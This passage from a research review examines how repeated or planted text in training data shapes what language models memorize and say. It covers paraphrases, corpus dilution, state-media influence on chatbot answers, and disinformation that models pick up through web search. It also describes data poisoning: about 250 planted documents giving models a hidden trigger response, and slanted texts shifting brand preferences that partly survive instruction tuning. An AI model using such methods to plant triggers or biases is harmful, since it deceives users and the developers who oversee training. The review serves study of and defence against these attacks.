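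|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two versions of a text with a tenth of the tokens changed add more to memorization than one exact copy. Paraphrases add much less, though the effect is larger when they keep more of the original word sequences. Replacing tokens with words that fit the context leads to only slightly more memorization than replacing them with random words. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memorization depends mainly on shared wording, but they caution that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

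The result also makes the early studies harder to interpret, because they counted only exact copies. In an earlier version of the work, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye examined repeated passages in The Pile. Almost 30 percent had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed, and 10 percent had as many near-copies as exact ones. Some passages that Carlini and colleagues counted as having 100 copies may therefore have had considerably more if near-copies are included.

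### Does the number of copies matter, or their share?

When Wei and colleagues planted the same texts the same number of times in a corpus five times as large, the models memorized them less on nearly every test. They call this dilution and conclude that the risk of memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. One likely reason is forgetting, since the model trains on five times as much other text between copies. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 94 percent of the sequences a model with 6.9 billion parameters had memorized occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples.

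The main opposing evidence comes from data poisoning, in which someone plants documents to make a model misbehave. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a narrow, abnormal response to a trigger phrase. About 250 planted documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough at any size.

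Part of the disagreement comes from what each team varied. In Souly and colleagues' main comparison, models grew along with the corpora. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so this growth could have offset the dilution. Wei and colleagues compared corpora using models of the same size. But Souly and colleagues also trained their two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of planted documents still mattered most, so model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

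The tasks also differ. A trigger phrase rarely appears in ordinary text, so training on the rest of the corpus does little to weaken the model's response to it. The planted documents also all teach the same simple association. To recite an essay, a model has to learn hundreds of specific word choices, while ordinary text constantly trains it to continue the same phrases in other ways. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it directly.

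Souly and colleagues' measure of success may also have missed some dilution. Every model that trained on 250 documents ended far above their threshold for a successful attack, so a moderately weaker effect would still have counted as a success. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a different trigger response, but they did not test whether such responses survive realistic post-training or whether more complex behavior would need more documents.

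The two results are compatible for a fringe text. In a given corpus, more copies of the text make memorization more likely. If the corpus grows and the number of copies stays the same, memorization of the wording should weaken, unless the developer also trains a larger model. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 is not an estimate of how many copies of an essay it takes for a model to recite it or adopt its views.

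### One, 20 or 600 copies

A model probably can't recite a text that has only one surviving copy. In the 2026 tests on Comma and Olmo 3, fewer than 1 percent of attempts succeeded for passages that occurred once. The model may still learn something from the text, as the planted test questions show.

The predicted effect of 20 copies depends heavily on how much dilution matters. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens measurably increased exact recitation of Wikipedia passages. Matching that share in the 5.93-trillion-token Olmo 3 mix would take about 950 copies. Twenty copies would be enough for a similar effect in Olmo 3 if only the number of copies mattered, but even 600 would be too few if only the share mattered. Neither 16 nor 950 is a threshold, because Wei and colleagues tested no level between 4 and 16, and a larger model might need fewer copies.

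Six hundred nearly identical copies of an essay should make a model much more likely to recite it than 20 would. But the 600 may be paraphrases, which survive deduplication more easily. At the rates Shilov and colleagues found, 600 paraphrases would increase memorization about as much as 80 to 200 exact copies. This estimate is rough because it extends results from small models and 100-token passages to a whole essay.

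None of these experiments planted extremist text. A manifesto might also be memorized unevenly, because other pages quote its slogans and best-known passages far more often than the rest.

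## How repeated text affects the views a model expresses

Researchers test memorization by comparing a model's output with the original text. A change in views has no original text to compare against, so they usually ask two models the same question and judge which answer is more favorable to a government, company or policy. The most thorough study of this kind traces Chinese state news from the newspapers that print it to the answers of commercial chatbots. No one appears to have done the same for extremist text.

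### State news in a Chinese corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues started with two collections of state-coordinated media in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). One contains about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had traced to scripts from the central government. The other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

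They searched for this text in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, a multilingual corpus whose builders had cleaned and deduplicated text from Common Crawl. Their measure was cosine similarity. If no five-word sequence occurs twice in the same document, it equals

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

where *A* and *B* are the sets of five-word sequences in the two documents. A pair counted as a match at 0.2 or above, which two documents of equal length reach when they share a fifth of their sequences. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged 86 percent of them to involve copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged 95 percent.

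The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The same method matched only 0.13 percent to articles from Chinese Wikipedia, although the two sets of source texts were similar in size. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword, while the rate for documents about soccer or the weather was close to the average.

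A deduplicated corpus can contain this many matches because the threshold is so low. Two documents of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.2 have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.11. At that level, FineWeb's MinHash settings would detect about one pair in three million.

The 3.1 million matched documents are not a count of exposures, because most share only some passages with a state article, and many are web pages that combine unrelated content. The total also combines matches to more than 600,000 different articles, so it does not show how many copies any one of them has.

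### Which sites carried the text

Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a Chinese government domain or one of 3,383 known Chinese news sites, compared with 8 percent of all documents in Chinese CulturaX. Most of the state wording was on other sites. The true share from official and news sites is probably somewhat higher than 12 percent, since the list must miss some of them.

The ten domains with the most matches include several state outlets and three sites that Waight and colleagues labeled as a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a fiction-reading service. Each of those three supplied more than 1,500 matched documents. A machine manufacturer has little reason to publish so much official text, so some of these sites may be content farms on reused domains. This is a guess from the labels, because the study does not examine how the text got there.

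Blocking the biggest carriers would achieve little. The top ten domains together supplied about 21,000 matched documents, less than 1 percent of the total.

Waight and colleagues think that reprinted scripts explain only part of the overlap. They consider standardized official language the more likely source of most of it, since such language spreads across the Chinese internet without anyone copying a whole article. A county office might write its own notice about a road project and fill half of it with approved phrases. Unlike scraped reposts, these documents share only the wording of key ideas.

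### Whether commercial models have learned the phrases

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave the companies' models a completion test. They used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media and the 1,000 most typical of other Chinese documents. Then they gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase to complete.

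The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. This is a demanding comparison because the other phrases are also very common. Several are reposting sites' disclaimers that a reprinted article does not necessarily reflect the site's own opinion.

This test is more lenient than the one Carlini and colleagues used. A completion counts as memorized if it can be turned into the real ending with character edits totaling less than 40 percent of the length. Many state phrases are also slogans, such as one that begins with "Xi Jinping's Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era" and continues with a numbered list of virtues. Speeches, textbooks and critical news reports quote such slogans, so a model could learn one without training on any of the articles in the two collections.

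The models may have guessed the shorter phrases, so Waight and colleagues also tried three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these passages, which is better evidence that whole articles were in the training data. For the shorter phrases, the researchers estimate that the state phrases were harder to predict than the comparison phrases, but they did not test phrases that the models could not have seen, as Cooper and colleagues did with newer Wikipedia entries.

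### Further training on scripted news

Finding state text in a corpus does not show that it changes a model's answers. To test this, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They made three versions of the model:

- **Scripted news:** articles that the government had written.
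- **Other state-controlled news:** unscripted articles similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length.
- **General web text:** documents from CulturaX that did not match either state collection.

The researchers saved a copy of each version of the model after every 6,400 documents, trained every copy to follow instructions using the same English examples, and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 model that hadn't been trained on the extra Chinese text. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would judge the answer more favorable about half the time.

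After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted state news and general web text also moved the answers in the government's favor, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

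The 80 percent figure measures how often an answer became more favorable, not how large the change was. The comparison between the two kinds of news is more informative because both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar events. The Chinese language and the choice of subject therefore cannot explain why scripted news had the stronger effect. The difference could have come from more favorable content or more uniform wording.

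Two conditions in the experiment made a large effect more likely. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, so little other text diluted the effect of the new articles. The new articles also came last in training, and Wei and colleagues found that models memorize text better when it comes late. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they present their results as evidence of a plausible mechanism and do not claim to reproduce how companies train their models.

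The effect also appeared in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the articles' simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. Answers in English changed too, though less than those in Chinese.

### More documents or more copies

The experiment varied the number of scripted articles a model was trained on and showed that thousands of documents with the same political line can shift the model's answers. It did not test whether 6,400 reposts of one article would do the same, which is the question that matters for content farms.

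Researchers could test how repetition affects a model's views by training three models on the same amount of text: the first on 6,400 different articles once each, the second on 64 articles 100 times each, and the third on a single article 6,400 times. The first model's views would probably shift most on questions that none of the articles directly answers, since Wei and colleagues found that paraphrases gave models more flexible knowledge than exact copies did. If the same is true of opinions, a content farm that rewrites an essay would change a model's views more than one that reposts it unchanged.

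Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution has the most influence when it produces a large amount of one kind of content, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training text and is spoken mostly in one country. A conspiracy essay that hundreds of English sites repost may have consistent phrasing, but English has more training text than any other language.

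The Chinese government can also delete opposing views. Waight and colleagues count this censorship as part of state influence because it removes critical text that a model might otherwise learn from. A content farm can add copies of an essay but cannot remove the pages that refute it.

### Asking in Chinese and in English

If Chinese state media has affected commercial models, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5 with 70 questions about Chinese leaders and institutions. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. The assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese more favorable 75 percent of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 53 percent, close to chance.

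They then had a language model judge a larger set of questions.

| Model | Chinese answer more favorable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The gap was bigger in each company's larger model. Answers about Russia and North Korea were also often more favorable in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Waight and colleagues got similar results with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

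These comparisons do not isolate the effect of scripted news. Chinese writers may write more warmly about their own country even without government direction, and a model trained on their work would answer more warmly in Chinese. Developers may also do more of their post-training in English. The Llama experiment helps isolate the effect, because general Chinese web text moved the answers less than scripted news did. However, it involved a different model and a different kind of training.

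A developer's decisions can have an even more visible effect. When Waight and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-4o and to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, DeepSeek's answer was more favorable to China 99 percent of the time. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four leading models, also found that DeepSeek favors China, although DeepSeek also rated some Western leaders highly. An auditor cannot tell from one model's favorable answer alone whether it came from the pretraining corpus or from the developer's later choices.

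### The pattern in 37 countries

Waight and colleagues tested whether China is a special case by selecting 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway, that are each home to at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers. They asked four models around 130 questions about each country, its institutions and its leaders, once in the national language and once in English.

In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favorable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two languages gave similar results, or the national language was slightly less favorable. The pattern mostly held when the researchers compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. They also asked about the United States and China in the same languages and confirmed that the pattern was specific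 to the country's own government.

This is still a correlation across 37 countries. Countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much people write online and how openly they criticize officials. The study also did not measure how much state media each language's training data contains, so it cannot link a country's result to the number of state media documents or the number of copies of each.

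Most of the models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues repeated the completion test, the comparison between Chinese and English, and the 37-country study with the newest models available at publication, and reported on a companion website that the earlier results held.

### Forty slanted texts, repeated many times

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often inserted comments survive filtering, also trained models on such comments. Their experiment more closely resembles reposting because each model saw a small number of texts repeatedly.

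Researchers wrote short questions and answers that favored one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The answers gave different reasons, such as comfort, cost or safety. For each experiment, they mixed 40 of these texts into ordinary web text from Dolma 3 and trained a model from scratch. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the slanted texts made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the training tokens.

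To measure the effect, the researchers took 20 similar texts that the model had not trained on, made a second version of each with the company names swapped, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no preference would favor the planted company half the time, and models trained without any slanted text did so 51 to 57 percent of the time.

Graf and colleagues give the share of slanted text but not the number of repetitions, which can be estimated. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, and a slanted text of 37 or 38 words is roughly 50 tokens long. For a model with *N* parameters and a share *q* of slanted text, each of the 40 texts therefore appeared about

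$$\frac{40\,N\,q}{40\times 50}=\frac{Nq}{50}$$

times. The table shows the shift toward the favored company, in percentage points, compared with a model of the same size that had no slanted text. It covers texts laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

| Parameters | Share of slanted text | Copies of each text (estimate) | Shift in base model | Shift after instruction tuning |
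|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 13 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 130 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 140 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 260 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 1,300 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 2,600 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 26,000 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the base models, the shift follows the number of copies of slanted text more closely than that text's share of the training data. The smallest model with 130 copies and the 709-million-parameter model with 140 shifted by similar amounts, although the share was ten times as large for the smaller model. This resembles the result of Souly and colleagues, but here too a larger model may learn more from each copy.

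The effect also levels off. Raising the number of copies from 2,600 to 26,000 changed almost nothing, so once sites have reposted a text thousands of times, further reposts may add little.

Because the test texts were new to the models, the shift reflects a preference that carried over to other wording, not recitation alone. But the test texts followed the same pattern as the training texts, often down to the phrase "is the better brand", so the models may have learned little more than which name goes in which position. Graf and colleagues did not train a comparison model on thousands of different slanted texts, so the experiment cannot show whether repetition shifts preferences more or less than variety does.

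### How much survives instruction tuning

After pretraining, Graf and colleagues taught the models to follow instructions, using chat and safety examples that contained none of the slanted text. When the share of slanted text was 0.1 percent, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift, the 709-million-parameter model about 4 percent, and the largest 14 percent. At the lower shares, the largest model kept closer to 20 percent of a shift that was no larger. The remaining shift in the two largest models was 1 to 3 points, some of which could be due to chance.

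The layout of the slanted texts also mattered. When the researchers removed the labels that marked the question and the answer, the base models shifted as much as before, but after instruction tuning the effect nearly disappeared in the two largest models. Content farm articles have no such labels, so the unlabeled texts are probably the closest to reposts.

Llama 2 also went through instruction tuning after its extra training on Chinese news, yet its answers remained much more favorable to the government. Several differences could explain this. Waight and colleagues trained Llama on the articles just before instruction tuning, whereas Graf and colleagues spread their texts through pretraining. Llama's instruction tuning was in English, but the questions were in Chinese, so the tuning may have affected Chinese answers less. The scripted articles were also far more numerous and varied than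 Graf and colleagues' 40 short texts about companies.

Neither experiment is much evidence of how post-training would affect extremist views. Developers have little reason to correct a preference for Boeing, but they train chatbots to reject hatred and calls for violence. They pay less attention to obscure conspiracy theories, which might therefore survive post-training more easily, though no one appears to have tested this.

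The amounts in the experiment are also large for a single text. In the Olmo 3 training mix, 0.001 percent is about 59 million tokens, or 59,000 copies of a 1,000-token essay. If the number of copies matters more than their share of the mix, a few hundred could be enough to shift a base model, but that extrapolates from small models to a much larger one.

### The overall political leaning of a corpus

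Fringe text could also affect a model's general political outlook. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and had two language models label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The revised version of the paper from 2026 gives these shares:

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
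|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3 instruction data | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The first four rows are pretraining data, and the last two are post-training data. Dolmino 3 comes from a later stage of pretraining than Dolma 3. Every source contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. In tests on labeled news articles, the classifiers missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real difference may be larger.

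Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' own positions on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue they counted the documents that supported a policy, *S*, and those that opposed it, *O*, and computed

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

For example, 300 documents in favor and 100 against give a score of 0.5. The study scored the models on 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. It asked about each statement in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version, because models often change their answer when the wording changes.

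Models tended to support the policies that their training data supported, and the average correlation between the data scores and the model scores was 0.88. The correlation was already 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, so post-training did not create it. For Pythia, a model trained on The Pile, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

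### Why the correlation is not proof of a cause

Ceron and colleagues state that their result does not establish causation. Each correlation is calculated from only eight issues, so its true size is uncertain. For Falcon 2, the model trained on RefinedWeb, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.98.

Another limitation is that the pretraining corpora score nearly the same on the eight issues, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of corpora. Falcon 2's positions would therefore probably match Dolma 3 almost as well as RefinedWeb, even though Falcon 2 never trained on Dolma 3, so the study cannot show that a model takes its positions from its own corpus in particular. To establish a cause, researchers would have to train the same model on versions of a corpus that differ only in their mix of political documents.

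Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that fringe text sets a model's overall leaning. About 6 percent of the documents in the Dolma 3 sample leaned left or right. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about 1 in 2,000 documents in the original Dolma is extremist or hateful. If the rate is the same in the Dolma 3 sample, it contains about 120 politically slanted documents for each extremist or hateful one. Nine of the ten extremist texts that Mattheis identified were right-wing, yet the models mostly supported left-leaning positions. If fringe text determined the models' leanings, they would more likely have supported right-leaning ones.

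A text that has little influence on a model's answers to general questions could still affect its answers on a narrow subject. State-coordinated wording appears in 1.64 percent of Chinese documents overall but in up to 24 percent of those on certain political subjects. Believers may also have written most of the pages about an obscure conspiracy theory, because journalists and scientists never refuted it. A few hundred reposts could then make up a large share of the model's training text on that subject. Testing the model with broad questions about welfare or migration would not reveal the effect.

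### When a chatbot searches the web

Auditors test finished chatbots by asking about a false claim and recording whether the chatbot repeats it. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and add the text of the pages they find to the model's input, so a repeated claim may come from a page published that morning rather than from the pretraining corpus.

Copying works differently in search, where a page only has to appear among the results to influence an answer. It does not have to survive quality filters or deduplication, and how often it appeared in training doesn't matter. A single page can be enough when nobody else has written about the subject, a gap researchers call a data void. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a data void as a search that returns few results from legitimate sources, and notes that hostile states may be targeting these gaps.

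The Pravda network drew attention to the issue in early 2025. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard had identified about 150 sites in the network. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, had warned a month earlier that the network seemed aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. It called this "LLM grooming".

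Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence that LLM grooming was working. From Manchester and Bern, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute such references to data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources.

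A later audit reached a much higher figure. The Global Disinformation Index, which rates the disinformation risk of news sites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). Claude repeated contested or false claims in 70 percent of its 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71 percent of its 128.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. GDI deliberately asked about data voids, which are claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. According to GDI, it had not, so mainstream news had no capture to report. Better-known claims attract fact-checks that a search can find. In a test described in the UTS article, ChatGPT and Copilot were each given two false stories from NewsGuard's audits,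 including one about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump. Both chatbots called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. Neither 5 nor 70 percent is an estimate of how often chatbots repeat disinformation in ordinary use.

The models also did not always endorse the claims they repeated. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 percent of the answers that repeated one, and Claude did so in 28 percent. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of these answers, compared with 20 percent for Mistral. Claude attributed the report that Volnoye had been captured to Russia's Defense Ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times and got four kinds of answer, ranging from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

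### Telling search from training

GDI also tested blocking one of the two routes by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. In 34 matched pairs of answers, sites on the list appeared in 30 answers without the exclusion and in one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, a real difference could have gone unnoticed. If there was none, other sites may have carried the same claims, as reposting would cause, or the wording of the questions may have encouraged agreement.

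Counting the links in an answer is also an unreliable test. Claude searched in two ways, and only one produced citations, so GDI had to read the answers to work out which sources Claude had used.

Differences between languages are just as hard to interpret when a chatbot can search. In a separate audit, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false pro-China claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. This fits the findings of Waight and colleagues, but searches in the two languages also return different pages, which could explain the gap. The GPT and Claude versions in Waight and colleagues' main tests did not search the web by default, so those results are better evidence about training.

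If a claim first appeared after a model's training data ends, the model can only have found it through search or in the question itself. An older claim could also come from the training data, so an auditor would have to ask about it with search turned on and then off. Even without search, the answer would reflect post-training as well as the pretraining corpus. The DFRLab audit avoided both problems by testing a base model, but it measured recitation rather than the views the model expressed.
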